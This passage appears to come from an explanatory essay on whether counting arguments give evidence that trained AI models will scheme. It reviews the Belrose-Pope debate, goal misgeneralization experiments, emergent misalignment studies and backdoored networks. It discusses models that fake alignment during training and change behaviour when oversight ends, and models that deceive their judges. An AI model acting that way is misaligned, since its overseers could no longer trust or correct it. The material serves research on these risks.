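Gradient descent does much better in one such case. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues for a two-layer linear network with suitable measurements. In that setting, gradient descent with small steps and very small random starting weights reaches a low test loss with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues believe the two theorems give the first formal proof that guess-and-check can be worse than gradient descent. However, the two methods draw their weights from different distributions. The variance of the starting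 weights has to shrink quickly as the network widens in the gradient descent theorem, while the guess-and-check theorem keeps it fixed apart from the usual scaling.

Guess-and-check can succeed when the depth grows and the width stays fixed. The theorem assumes a linear network, suitable measurements and a target matrix with rank one and norm one (its squared entries add up to 1). It also assumes that each random product of weight matrices is rescaled to norm one. Under these conditions, the probability is at most of order 1/depth that a network that fits the training data has a test loss above a fixed multiple of the training cutoff.

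The reason is that a product of many random matrices tends to stretch one direction far more than the others. If each layer stretched one direction 1.5 times as much as another, 20 layers would stretch it about 3,300 times as much. Deep random products are therefore almost always close to rank one, like the target. This tendency might well be a disadvantage if the target had rank two, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

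Alexander and colleagues do not prove a corresponding result for gradient descent as depth grows, but they tested gradient descent and guess-and-check on five-by-five matrices with 15 measurements. Guess-and-check got worse with width until it did no better than a random draw, but it improved with depth up to ten layers. Gradient descent generalized well throughout, though less well in the width experiment that used leaky ReLU activations, which are not antisymmetric.

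### Why these theorems don't contradict each other

The positive guarantees require the number of examples, n, to grow faster than the width of the large network, W. Alexander and colleagues instead keep the data fixed while W grows without limit. Then wdWD/n soon exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so the guarantees are compatible with guess-and-check failing.

The basic bound also does not guarantee success in the matrix problem. Suppose each of the 25 entries in a wide random product comes close enough to its target value with probability 0.05. If the entries are treated as independent, p is 0.05²⁵ and ln(1/p) is about 75. With 15 measurements, the limit on the error would be 500 percent. Adding many more measurements would remove the problem, because 25 independent ones determine the whole matrix. A learner could manage with fewer by using the small number of patterns in a low-rank matrix,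 but wide random products are not biased toward low rank.

The two kinds of theorem also define error differently. The positive guarantees cover only error on new examples from the training distribution, while the matrix test evaluates error on exactly the measurements that the training data do not determine.

The difference is reversed for depth. Madhow and Wang's upper limit on the error rises with the depth D, while guess-and-check improves with depth in Alexander and colleagues' linear model. But the actual error can fall even as the upper limit rises. Peleg and Hein's image experiments, in which depth usually hurt random networks and width made little difference, don't contradict either theorem. Their networks used neither the rescaling nor the linear layers on which the depth theorem depends, and their training sets were far too small for the positive guarantees to apply.

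## Is the argument for scheming the same as the argument for overfitting?

The counting argument for overfitting, which counts functions, predicts that networks will fail on new examples. But trained networks rarely fail that badly, and even random networks that fit the training data usually do better than guessing. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used this to object to the counting argument for scheming. They claim that it has the same form as the argument for overfitting, so anyone who rejects the argument for overfitting should also reject the one for scheming. Several of the researchers they criticized replied that Belrose and Pope attack the wrong count.

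### The two arguments side by side

Belrose and Pope apply Carlsmith's strict counting argument to overfitting, which here means fitting the training data but failing on new examples. In premises, their version is:

1. Among the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new examples than succeed.
2. If most of the possible results of training are of one kind, training will probably produce that kind.
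3. So training will probably produce a network that fails on new examples.

The argument for scheming has a different first premise, that most models that score well in training are schemers, but it needs the same second premise. The overfitting argument has a true first premise and a false conclusion, so the second premise must be false as a general rule. Without that rule, a large number of possible schemers is no reason to expect training to produce one.

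Belrose and Pope's example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that assign a sum to every pair is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, or about 10^430,100,828. The training set in an experiment by Caballero and colleagues had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of these functions get all 992 right. If those were all equally likely, the network would solve a new problem about once in 20,000 tries. Belrose and Pope could not get standard software to compute the share of them that solve more than half of the new problems. Estimating its logarithm gives a share of roughly one in 10^185,000,000, yet the trained networks generalized.

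Belrose and Pope argue that real networks can compute the bad functions, so these can't be excluded from the count as impossible. They cite the poisoned networks of Huang and colleagues, which fit the training data but do no better than guessing on new points. They add that wider networks can compute more bad functions but usually generalize better, and never worse, if the starting weights and learning rate are scaled to the width. In Peleg and Hein's tests, though, only SGD clearly benefited from extra width, so the improvement is evidence more about SGD's bias than about volume.

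Belrose and Pope also cite work by John Miller and colleagues as showing that training performance predicts test performance even when the test data look quite different from the training data. A commenter objected that the work seems mainly to compare performance on ordinary test data with performance on unusual test data. If so, it provides little evidence about overfitting, because a network that had memorized its training set would already do badly on the ordinary test data.

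The addition example refutes the second premise as a general rule. But the same inference works well for a lottery, because the draw gives every ticket the same chance. Most tickets lose, so a given ticket will almost certainly lose. The example therefore shows that a count is useful only with some reason to think the selection is roughly even. It doesn't show that the more numerous kind is unlikely.

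### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule that every possible outcome should get the same probability unless there is reason to think some are favored. They reject the principle altogether. They say it works for coins and dice only because people make them to behave that way. Even then, it works only for one description of the outcomes. If a die were equally likely to end up in any orientation in space, for example, dice would often come to rest on a corner.

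The underlying problem is that the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. A standard example is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter, and nothing else is known about their sizes. The probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a meter is 1/2 if all side lengths are equally likely, 1/4 if all face areas are, and 1/8 if all volumes are. These are three descriptions of the same cubes, and the principle gives no reason to prefer one.

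Carlsmith replied that people rely on something like this principle all the time, including in cases that nobody designed to be fair. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, and there is no other evidence, it seems right to give each resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer. He asked critics to explain such cases in a way that also shows why similar reasoning should not give schemers a substantial probability.

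This is a good reason not to reject every use of indifference, but everyone agrees on what counts as one resident of the town, which isn't true of goals. For neural networks, counting functions and counting settings of the weights can give opposite answers about the same set of networks, as the ten-input example near the beginning shows. Someone who accepts the principle still has to choose what to count, and "one goal" is much less clearly defined than either a function or a setting of the weights.

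### Whether goals could be a special case

A defender of the counting argument could accept all this about functions but say that goals are different. Belrose and Pope build this defense from a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. In the cube factory, if the machine sets the side length and the volume follows from it, one should spread probability evenly over lengths. Similarly, if an AI has a goal that explains its behavior, one could spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviors. The argument for overfitting would then fail because it counts behaviors, but the argument for scheming would survive.

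They reply that this requires a "goal slot", a part of the network that holds the goal and whose contents could change without changing the rest. They doubt that training would produce one, because a network that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of knowledge that is useless for its actual goal. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people summarize those habits when they talk about its goals.

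They argue that a system might not pursue even an explicit internal objective. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes surgical plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the language model proposed more plans, the system would find ones that happen to get very low scores from the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but it would not scheme against lawyers.

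The example shows that an objective inside a system need not become a goal that the system pursues in the world, but it doesn't rule out trained systems that have such goals. Carlsmith points out that people often do act on explicit goals, as when someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there. If advanced models plan this way, their goals will explain much of their behavior. The researcher John Wentworth goes further and argues that training would favor a general-purpose search procedure for the same reason it favors solutions that generalize, namely that one procedure can replace many separate habits. He concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of such a procedure yet.

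Belrose later wrote that the essay was not meant to deny that some AI systems will be well described as having goals. She called the section on goals a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference. The objection from overfitting therefore doesn't depend on that section.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic whose version of the counting argument was among those the essay criticized, agreed in the comments that counting functions is useless. He said one should instead count the programs, or the weight settings, that produce each function. In his view, the argument for overfitting goes wrong by assuming that there is only one way to implement the correct rule.

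His example is a set of points on a straight line. A learner could store the line, or it could memorize every point and do anything elsewhere. Suppose a program is a string of 1,000 bits, the rule for the line takes 100 bits, and a table of the training points takes 500. If the computer ignores whatever follows the rule, the other 900 bits can take any values, so 2⁹⁰⁰ strings implement the line. A string that contains the table has only 500 bits left. Whether the computer ignores those bits or uses them to determine its answers on new points, there are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ such strings. The strings for the one correct function therefore outnumber those for all the memorizing functions combined by about 10¹²⁰ to 1.

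Buzaglo and colleagues use the same kind of redundancy in their proofs about random networks, where the weights of disconnected units correspond to the ignored bits. Hubinger's correction therefore has support from real network designs as well as from imaginary computers. The correction removes the prediction that networks will overfit, so a defender of the argument for scheming can accept every experiment that Belrose and Pope cite.

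It is less clear what the corrected count implies about schemers. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes 50 bits. A schemer can have almost any goal, so those bits can take almost any value, but it may need s extra bits for whatever leads it to conclude that it should behave as intended during training. If the two kinds of model are otherwise the same, there are 2^(50 − s) schemers for every non-schemer. Schemers are then about a million times more common if s is 30, and about a million times rarer if s is 70. Both results already account for the huge number of possible goals.

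Nobody knows what these two numbers would be for a real network, or whether bits are a good unit for them. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of the weights directly, but that we don't understand parameter space well enough to do it effectively. He reasons instead about idealized substitutes, such as the programs a universal computer would run if fed random bits. He said he had no airtight proof that deception is likely and that his assumptions could well be wrong, though he considers the basic style of reasoning sound.

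Belrose replied that random bit strings have "zero relevance to deep learning". She argued that the simplicity that matters is the bias of a network with random starting weights toward functions whose output varies slowly with the input. She also objected to calling a calculation based on the distribution of the starting weights a counting argument, since it gives the possibilities unequal probabilities from the start, though she allowed that this may be a matter of words. Her measure is fairly close to Hubinger's. He wants to count settings of the weights, and she wants to weight them by how likely they are before training. They disagree about whether anyone has given a reason to think that schemers fill a large share of that space. Belrose said that the claim that they do is empirical and could easily turn out to be false.

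### The volume of schemers

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, read a draft of the essay and wrote a related memo, which he published in March 2024. He thinks both arguments count the wrong things. He says a repaired version would have to estimate the volumes of parameter space that do and do not lead to scheming, including the many ways a network can implement the same function, which is much harder than counting functions. He notes some evidence that volume approximates how often SGD finds a function, as Mingard and colleagues also found for small classification tasks.

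Hubinger's defense did not persuade Turner, who argued that if nobody understands parameter space well enough to count in it, the existing arguments for scheming cannot have been based on such a count. He considers random bit strings even less relevant than functions, because neural networks do at least compute functions. His criticism carries some weight because he wrote two papers on the tendency of most goals to favor seeking power, and he now describes both as irrelevant counting arguments.

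Turner's conclusion is narrower than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay. He denies that counting gives any real evidence that a model trained to predict text and then lightly trained on human feedback will start to scheme. He explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and he worries about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects. Carlsmith's estimate of 25 percent is about models that already pursue goals, so one could accept Turner's conclusion and still think scheming fairly likely in those models.

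The analogy with overfitting therefore refutes the weighting that makes all functions equally likely. But a weighting that makes overfitting rare could still make schemers common. Overfitting is rare under such a weighting because memorized answers use up a lot of the network's weights. A schemer would not have to memorize the right answers, since it could work them out the same way an honest model does and give them for a different reason.

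### Carlsmith's hazy version

Before the essay appeared, Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds the hazy argument most convincing. It gives scheming substantial probability because many different goals could lead to it. They answered with a hazy argument for overfitting, which says that because a network can overfit in many ways, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a special reason to expect otherwise. In practice, networks don't usually overfit badly, so Belrose and Pope conclude that this style of argument fails too.

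Carlsmith replied that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone had seen the evidence. He extended his example of Bob, whose favorite food we don't know, in a town where most of the restaurants are Chinese. Suppose we learn that Bob played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. Counting leisure venues would have misled us about what he did, but it still seems strange to become confident from this that he did not eat at a Chinese restaurant.

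Simple arithmetic can partly show how much one failure should count against the hazy argument. Suppose someone thinks such arguments are equally likely to be useful, meaning the outcome with "many ways" happens half the time, or useless, meaning it happens 5 percent of the time. Before seeing any evidence, they would give scheming a probability of 27.5 percent. Learning that networks don't overfit would lower this to about 20.5 percent, while a total of ten separate failures of this kind would lower it to about 5 percent.

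The numbers are invented, but the example shows where the two sides differ. Belrose and Pope write of a mountain of evidence because networks generalize on many tasks. But these successes probably share a cause, the biases of networks and SGD, so they are closer to one failure of the hazy argument than to thousands. They should reduce confidence in the argument, but not to nearly zero.

Carlsmith also considers a stronger use of the overfitting evidence, which might reveal a property that SGD prefers and schemers lack. That would be direct evidence against scheming, but he asks what the property could be. If SGD prefers models that behave similarly on training data and new data, a schemer may well have that property, because it pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but some people think schemers would have simpler goals. He says a worked-out answer would be much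 more useful than further debate about indifference, and that good evidence about SGD's biases could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

He adds that the essay leaves out two arguments for scheming that depend on the path of training. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal early on, for reasons unrelated to scheming, and begins to scheme once it understands that it is in training. In the other, SGD moves the model to the nearest goal that earns a high reward, and that goal happens to be a schemer's. Liu and colleagues' experiments are a reason to take such possibilities seriously, because plain SGD reached much worse solutions when it started from a network that had memorized random labels. An estimate of volumes before training could miss such an effect, whether it made scheming more or less likely.

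### Did people engineer overfitting away?

One commenter objected that overfitting is rare today only because researchers spent years learning how to prevent it. Someone training a network without that knowledge would probably have seen it overfit several times. Nobody has yet learned how to prevent scheming, so on this view the fact that modern networks rarely overfit is not reassuring about scheming, and there may be only one chance to prevent it.

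The random-sampling results mostly contradict the claim about overfitting. Random sampling has no training procedure to improve, yet the networks sampled by Peleg and Hein and by Pakman and colleagues did far better than guessing on new images. Zhang and colleagues' trained networks also generalized without data augmentation or weight decay.

But people also choose a network's design and starting weights, and experiments in *Neural Redshift* and by Peleg and Hein show that these choices matter a great deal. So the commenter is probably wrong that ordinary networks would overfit disastrously without years of work on training methods, but right that some of their success comes from designs people kept because they generalized.

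Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, made a related criticism of the essay's claim that deep learning favors networks that generalize as people want. He wrote that neural networks have no bias toward human wishes as such, but that people have learned to predict roughly how a network will generalize, and that when it goes wrong they collect different data and try again. The essay's side replied that networks generalize as people want partly because of good design, and partly because brains and artificial networks are similar and learn from the same world. These explanations are compatible with Kokotajlo's. But the more this result depends on people noticing and correcting mistakes, the less it can be taken for granted where mistakes are hard to see.

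### From weak evidence to 0.1 percent

Belrose and Pope end by putting the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which is a much stronger claim than that the counting argument fails. Pope confirmed in the comments that he meant any scheming that nobody trained for, including scheming that doesn't end in catastrophe.

Matthew Barnett agreed with much of their criticism but not with this figure. He considers the strict argument very weak and the hazy one somewhat stronger but still weak, partly because similar reasoning fails elsewhere in deep learning. He objected that weak evidence is not the same as no evidence, and that it is too early to be so sure about how future systems will work inside. Belrose answered that it is fine to write "no evidence" when the amount is negligible.

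Barnett himself worries that training could reward deception directly, for example when a model gets a better score by misleading the people who judge it. In Carlsmith's terminology, a model that lies only because training rewarded lying is not a schemer, since a schemer performs well as a means to some later goal. Barnett added that people deceive each other for power all the time, and societies manage to keep the harm tolerable. He expects the same of AI systems about as well aligned as humans. Belrose expects AI systems to be much better aligned than humans, because developers have far more control over an AI system than anyone has over another person.

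Barnett is right about the figure. Showing that an argument for scheming is bad removes a reason to expect scheming, but it isn't evidence that scheming won't happen. Getting from Carlsmith's 25 percent to 0.1 percent would take evidence about 330 times more likely to turn up if models don't scheme than if they do. Starting from 5 percent, the factor would still have to be about 50.

The essay offers two brief reasons of this kind. The first is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. The second is that networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle cue. The first reason is weaker for models that write out their reasoning step by step, since each step can build on the ones before. Training can overcome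 the tendency in the second, as it does when a network memorizes random labels. Both reasons may lower the probability of scheming, but neither comes with a measurement that would justify a factor of 50.

### Later versions of the dispute

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges extends the criticism to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argued in a 2025 book that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Gyges compares their reasoning to a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that a working protein is far too rare to arise by chance, but evolution modifies proteins that already work. For example, the proteins behind red and green color vision are about 96 percent similar. Gyges argues that MIRI likewise relies on the size of the space of possible minds, even though developers start from human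 data and existing models and move in fairly small steps.

The comparison with evolution is a fair objection to anyone who treats training as a random draw from all possible minds, but as an argument about schemers it is weaker than the comparison with overfitting. Natural selection finds rare proteins because it can act on the difference between proteins that work and proteins that don't. Training has no such difference to act on when a schemer and an honest model perform equally well. Overfitting is the closer parallel because the new examples also play no part in training, and networks usually get them right anyway.

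After the MIRI book came out, a reviewer gave *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* a score of +9 for its main point, despite disliking its philosophy. The reviewer cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent was supposed to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right edge of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels was enough to fix this. The agent learned the intended rule, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

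The reviewer later lowered the score to +1 because of a reply by the researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes pointed out that the game-playing agent was far too simple to scheme. Moving the coin works only on an agent that isn't pretending. A model that understands its training and cares about almost anything in the long term has a reason to give the right answers, so no set of training examples can rule out its goal.

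Byrnes also considers the objection that deception and long-term planning are complicated, and therefore unlikely. He accepts this for networks in general. But the debate is about very capable AI, which by assumption can already do both, so he thinks the complexity of these abilities no longer counts against schemers. In the calculation with 50 bits, this would bring s close to zero, though perhaps not all the way, because a model could be able to deceive without being disposed to. Byrnes grants that deception takes extra computation, since the model has to keep track of both the truth and its story, but he suspects that this is very little evidence against scheming. The reviewer admitted to having assumed that networks favor solutions that are quick to compute.

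The dispute continued in May 2026 with a forum post about Bertrand's paradox, a problem much like the cube factory. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the center along a radius, or its midpoint at random. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until one describes the selection process, and that the same is true of a random superintelligent AI.

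A commenter replied that the choice hardly matters, because friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space that wasn't set up to favor them. The author answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution has produced legs repeatedly. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still gives counting arguments some weight, but less the further they are from how developers actually train these systems. However, evolution favored legs because animals with legs could do things that others could not. The example is reassuring about AI only if something in training favors honest models over schemers that perform just as well.

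## Whether low test error says anything about hidden goals

Volume might favor honest models over schemers that perform equally well, but the experiments with random and poisoned networks don't show whether it does. Almost all of these experiments sort networks by their error on new examples from the training distribution, and a successful schemer would also have low error on those.

Suppose networks with low test error make up 90 percent of the volume that fits the training data. Overfitting is then not the usual result of a random draw, but we still don't know what share of the 90 percent would act differently once oversight ends. If the share is one in a thousand, a random draw produces a network that would do so about 0.09 percent of the time. If the share is 99 percent, the figure is about 89 percent. Test error is the same in both cases. A larger test set from the same source wouldn't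 help, because networks that would change their behavior and networks that wouldn't both get the new examples right.

The theorems about guess-and-check have the same limitation, because they bound only the error on new examples from the training distribution. A schemer that misbehaves only in situations that never occur in training makes no such errors, so no amount of training data can rule it out. Even a schemer that occasionally misbehaves during training is hard to rule out if it does so rarely enough. In the earlier example, where random weights compute the target function with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, guess-and-check would need about 72 million examples to guarantee an error below one in a million.

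Alexander and colleagues' matrix test is closer to the question about schemers because it uses only measurements that the training data do not determine. Randomly drawn networks passed it when the target happened to match deep networks' bias toward rank one. By analogy, volume would favor honest models only if honest goals fit the network's bias better than a schemer's goals do.

### Extra machinery

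The main reason to expect schemers to fill little volume is that they seem to need everything an honest model needs and more. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that deceptive alignment (another name for scheming) depends on. The model must pursue goals, those goals must reach far into the future, and it must understand what its developers want and be aware of its own situation. It must then work out that acting as its developers want serves its goal. Any of these requirements that an honest model could do without would count toward the schemer's extra bits in the earlier 50-bit calculation.

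Poisoned networks provide the closest experimental support for the claim that a hidden goal would reduce basin volume. Like a schemer, a poisoned network has to do something besides fit the training data, and its basin is usually smaller. But it has to get many separate examples wrong, whereas a schemer could rely on a single rule for deciding when to stop cooperating. The experiments show that many extra wrong answers reduce basin volume, but not how much a hidden goal would reduce it.

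A schemer also has to do more work each time it acts, because it reasons from its own goal to the behavior that training rewards. Even Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk that otherwise argues for expecting schemers, accepts that they are slower. He doubts that this will prevent schemers from arising, because larger models, which can do more computation, work better. He adds that the smallest network able to fit the training data often generalizes worst. These points are a good reason to think developers won't restrict their models to the least possible computation. They are weaker evidence about schemers, since the number of weights is only a rough guide to how many reasoning steps a network can carry out.

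### Many simple goals would serve

Hubinger counters that a capable model may have the extra machinery anyway. He pictures such a model as having a world model, a planner, and a goal. He assumes that training is so varied and difficult that any model that does well must understand the world, including what its developers want from it. Honest models and schemers would then need nearly the same world model and planner, so their complexity would differ mainly in the goal.

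The intended goal may be complicated, and a model that has it built in must use weights to encode every detail. A schemer can have the simplest long-term goal, such as getting gold coins, and work out how to behave while it runs. As developers ask for more complicated behavior, the intended goal takes more bits to specify, while the schemer's goal can stay the same. Hubinger concludes that simplicity favors schemers, at least when the task is complicated enough.

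One objection to the claim that simpler goals favor schemers is that a schemer has to know what the developers want in order to pretend to share their goals, so its world model already contains that information. An honest model could use the same information and would need only a pointer to it. The schemer also needs a pointer to whatever it wants, such as gold coins. The comparison is then between two pointers, not between a long description and a short one. Partly for this reason, Carlsmith suspects that any advantage schemers get from simpler goals is small.

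In the earlier calculation, schemers lost their advantage once they needed as many extra bits as it takes to specify the intended goal. A pointer to a concept in the world model could specify that goal in only a few bits. If the world model contains a billion concepts, 30 bits are enough to pick out any one.

Hubinger anticipates the idea of a pointer and thinks it is hard to get right. He compares a model with a pointer to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother, but not if people raised it. A model might learn to do whatever a certain person says, or whatever a certain computer has stored, when the developers meant something else. If a correct pointer requires a combination of five concepts, it takes 150 bits in the example, and schemers would lose their advantage only if they needed 150 bits of extra machinery.

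Hubinger measures the gap in "bits underwater" but doesn't claim to know its size. If training selected purely by volume, 10 bits would mean that schemers fill 1,024 times as much space as honest models, and 10,000 bits would mean about 10³⁰¹⁰ times as much. He thinks developers could overcome the smaller gap fairly easily, while the larger one might require very different training methods.

Experiments have tested few of the premises on either side. Researchers have found that extra wrong answers usually shrink a basin. They have also found, in small networks, that random weights favor simple functions and that training often finds the same labelings as a random draw. They did not measure how many bits a long-term goal takes, how many more a schemer needs, or whether training favors the goal with the larger volume when two goals earn equal reward. The division into world model, planner and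 goal is also an assumption. Hubinger uses it because it is easy to analyze, and he says the clean version of his story is almost certainly false.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Training can leave a model's goal undetermined even when the model isn't scheming. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent in the game CoinRun that learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past enemies and obstacles competently, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization.

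*CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels. When the coin was placed randomly, the agent got it in 59.13 percent of levels, but a baseline agent used to check for accidental success got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference could just mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed the problem, because running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward there.

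Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in other games. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. It trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful and chests were scarce, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

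A trained agent may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall at the end of the level. But when the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases. Anyone counting goals would have to decide which component defines the agent's goal.

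Moving the coin in a few training levels worked in CoinRun, and so did spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of the level. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread them this way in a replication, the agent then found them anywhere. The maze was harder to fix, since the mouse kept using location as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. Byrnes's objection applies to all these remedies, since a successful schemer would lose no reward in the more varied levels.

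### Volume, task or path

Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn a substitute goal when it uses simpler features than the intended goal or when it gives more frequent feedback. Picking up keys, for example, happens earlier and more often than opening chests. The simplicity explanation is hard to separate from volume, because simple functions also tend to fill more of parameter space. The feedback explanation has more to do with how training proceeds.

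Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, connect goals to volume more directly. They study an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible policies, a policy being a rule for choosing actions. If we ignore smaller terms, the weight of a region of parameter space after n episodes is proportional to

exp(−n·G) · n^(−λ).

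Here G is the regret, or how far the average reward falls short of the best possible, and λ is the local learning coefficient, which is lower for simpler solutions. Suppose going to the corner has a regret 0.01 higher than going to the cheese, but a λ 50 lower. Training favors going to the corner until 0.01·n exceeds 50·ln n, at about 55,000 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies have the same regret, so training favors the simpler one however long it lasts.

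Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on an agent trained to find cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. Early in training, the agent moved up and left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, and the estimated λ rose. This matches the prediction that simple, less successful policies come first. But volume may not have caused this order, because ordinary gradient steps could also make the easiest improvement first.

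If the theory applied to schemers, two models with equal reward would differ only in the second factor, and the one with the lower λ would become more dominant as training went on. The theory doesn't determine whether that would be the schemer or the honest model. It also leaves out constant factors, which could matter in a real network.

Sometimes the preferred goal depends on a seemingly unimportant detail of the task. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze with the colored objects. They conclude that the agents seemed to prefer color because they had learned to detect the goal through one particular color channel of the image, and the choice of channel is arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could also change the preference. These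 results show that the preference isn't always as stable as in Hubinger's example, a classification task in which training always picks color over shape.

Networks trained from different seeds could differ even if the path of training didn't matter, because random draws from the fitting volume vary too. If networks that follow color filled 80 percent of that volume, one draw in five, on average, would give a network that doesn't. Training runs could also all agree because they share a bias that comes from SGD, so perfect agreement doesn't show that volume is responsible. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to compare how often training produces each goal with how much of the fitting volume is filled by networks with that goal.

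For language models, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tested whether the path taken during training affects the result by varying the training schedule. Emergent misalignment occurs when developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data, such as risky financial advice, and it starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In most cases misalignment increased as the training loss fell, and the different schedules did not lead to meaningfully better-aligned solutions. The paper acknowledges that all the runs may have reached the same minimum. The runs also started from models that had already been trained extensively, so the results are weak evidence about training from random weights.

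Hubinger gives a version of the argument that the nearest high-reward goal could be a schemer's. An agent might first learn a rough substitute for the intended goal, such as going right. Once the agent understands its training, turning that substitute into a long-term goal would immediately improve its performance, while correcting the substitute could take many more steps. The outcome might be different if the agent understood what people want before it had any long-term goals. Wheaton expects developers to keep training models on large amounts of text first, which makes that order more plausible.

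### Testing volume and frequency together

A direct test would use a small task that leaves the goal open. For example, a network could steer a mouse to cheese in a grid and have one extra input that indicates whether anyone is supervising. This input is always on during training. When it is off, some networks would still go to the cheese, and others, called switching networks here, would competently go somewhere else.

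Researchers would first build networks of both kinds, because they might never see a switching network otherwise. They could add training episodes with the signal off, rewarding one group for reaching the cheese and the other for reaching a corner. Both groups should get the same number of extra episodes, because Fan and colleagues found that even correct extra examples shrink basins. With the signal on, the two groups would also have to earn the same reward and choose their moves with nearly the same probabilities.

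A third group should learn a harmless switch, such as taking a different route of equal length when the signal is off. Without this group, a difference in volume might come from reacting to the signal rather than from the goal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) applies a similar principle to language models. It pairs each kind of fine-tuning that causes misalignment with a matched harmless one, and measures capability, coherence and refusals as well as eight kinds of misaligned behavior.

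Controls of this sort have to cover surface features too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost immediately, but most of the effect came from differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the content the same, the models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery.

Building networks this way only shows that both kinds exist. Estimating the total volume of each kind would take something like the Wang-Landau walks of Pakman and colleagues, with test accuracy replaced by behavior when the signal is off. To find how often training produces each kind, researchers would train thousands of networks with the signal always on and turn it off only afterward.

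Suppose that switching networks make up 2 percent of the fitting volume but 20 percent of the trained networks. Their odds would be 1 to 49 in a random draw from that volume and 1 to 4 after training, about 12 times what volume predicts. If they made up 2 percent of both, volume would have predicted the result well. Measuring rare outcomes takes many runs. For example, if 3,000 runs produced no switching network, the true rate would probably be below 0.1 percent.

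A network this small couldn't scheme, since it wouldn't represent the fact that it was in training or make long-term plans. The test could still help with the dispute over how much extra machinery a hidden goal needs. Researchers could repeat it with networks that already need the supervision signal for another part of the task. If switching networks took up a larger share of the volume than in the original test, this would support Hubinger's premise that a capable model can take on a hidden goal with little extra machinery.

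Misbehavior in deployed models can't replace such a test. A model that deceives its users provides evidence about its goals and possibly about scheming, but that evidence comes from one model, and training may have rewarded the deception directly. The evidence also doesn't show how much of parameter space deceptive models fill.

### Backdoored networks

A backdoored network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Researchers plant backdoors on purpose, so these networks are a convenient substitute for models with a hidden objective. Unlike a typical poisoned network, a backdoored network can do well on ordinary test examples.

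Curvature is only a rough guide to volume, but the available measurements don't suggest that a backdoor reliably makes a network sharp. *BackdoorBench* (2024) estimated the curvature of the loss for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the pictures poisoned. Most of the backdoored networks were at relatively flat points when measured on clean pictures. For some triggers that are the same in every picture, the loss was even flatter on pictures containing the trigger, which makes sense if one fixed trigger is an easy rule to learn. But another paper from the same project, also called *BackdoorBench* (2024), reports that an attack called WaNet left the loss very sharp even on clean pictures.

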